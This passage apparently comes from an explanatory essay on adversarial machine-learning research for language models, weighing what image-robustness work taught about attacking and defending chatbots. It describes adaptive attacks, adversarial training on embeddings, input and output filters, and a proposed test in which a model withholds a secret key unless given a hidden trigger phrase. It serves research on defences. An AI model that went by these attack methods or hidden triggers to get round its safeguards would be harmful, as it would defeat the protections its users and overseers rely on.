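Researchers disagree about whether a decade of work on the norm ball prepared the field for language models. Rando and colleagues titled the 2026 version of their paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They call for narrow formal problems, but also present the counterargument that the field could have invented a toy problem for text, such as limiting how much of a sentence an attacker may change, and chose to study real attackers instead.

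Schwinn and colleagues think researchers can learn from the image literature to publish the model, test it with adaptive attacks, and compare results on a shared leaderboard. They doubt that outsiders will check language-model defences as thoroughly as they checked image defences, because each test costs far more. They also acknowledge, against their own position, that people found some of the simplest weaknesses of language models by studying the real problem, after automated attacks had missed them.

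The mathematical tools carried over to language models, since adversarial training on embeddings reuses projected gradient descent and the nested objective almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues found that training in a small region around each request left the model vulnerable to ordinary rewordings, much as L∞ training had left image classifiers vulnerable to changes outside the ball. This gives some support to the claim that the focus on norm balls delayed better methods, but nobody can say how much sooner researchers would have found them if they had spent those years on something else.

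Experience with images can also make people too pessimistic about defending language models. Detectors of small image perturbations mostly failed, but Schwinn and colleagues report strong results from filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A text filter can look for forbidden content, whereas an image detector had to find a faint pattern in a picture that otherwise looked normal.

Researchers can also get an exact score without restricting the input. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a specific hidden phrase. An attacker may write anything, and a program can check whether the key appears in the answer. Research groups could then agree on whether an attack had succeeded, but resisting attacks in this test would not show that a model is safe to release.
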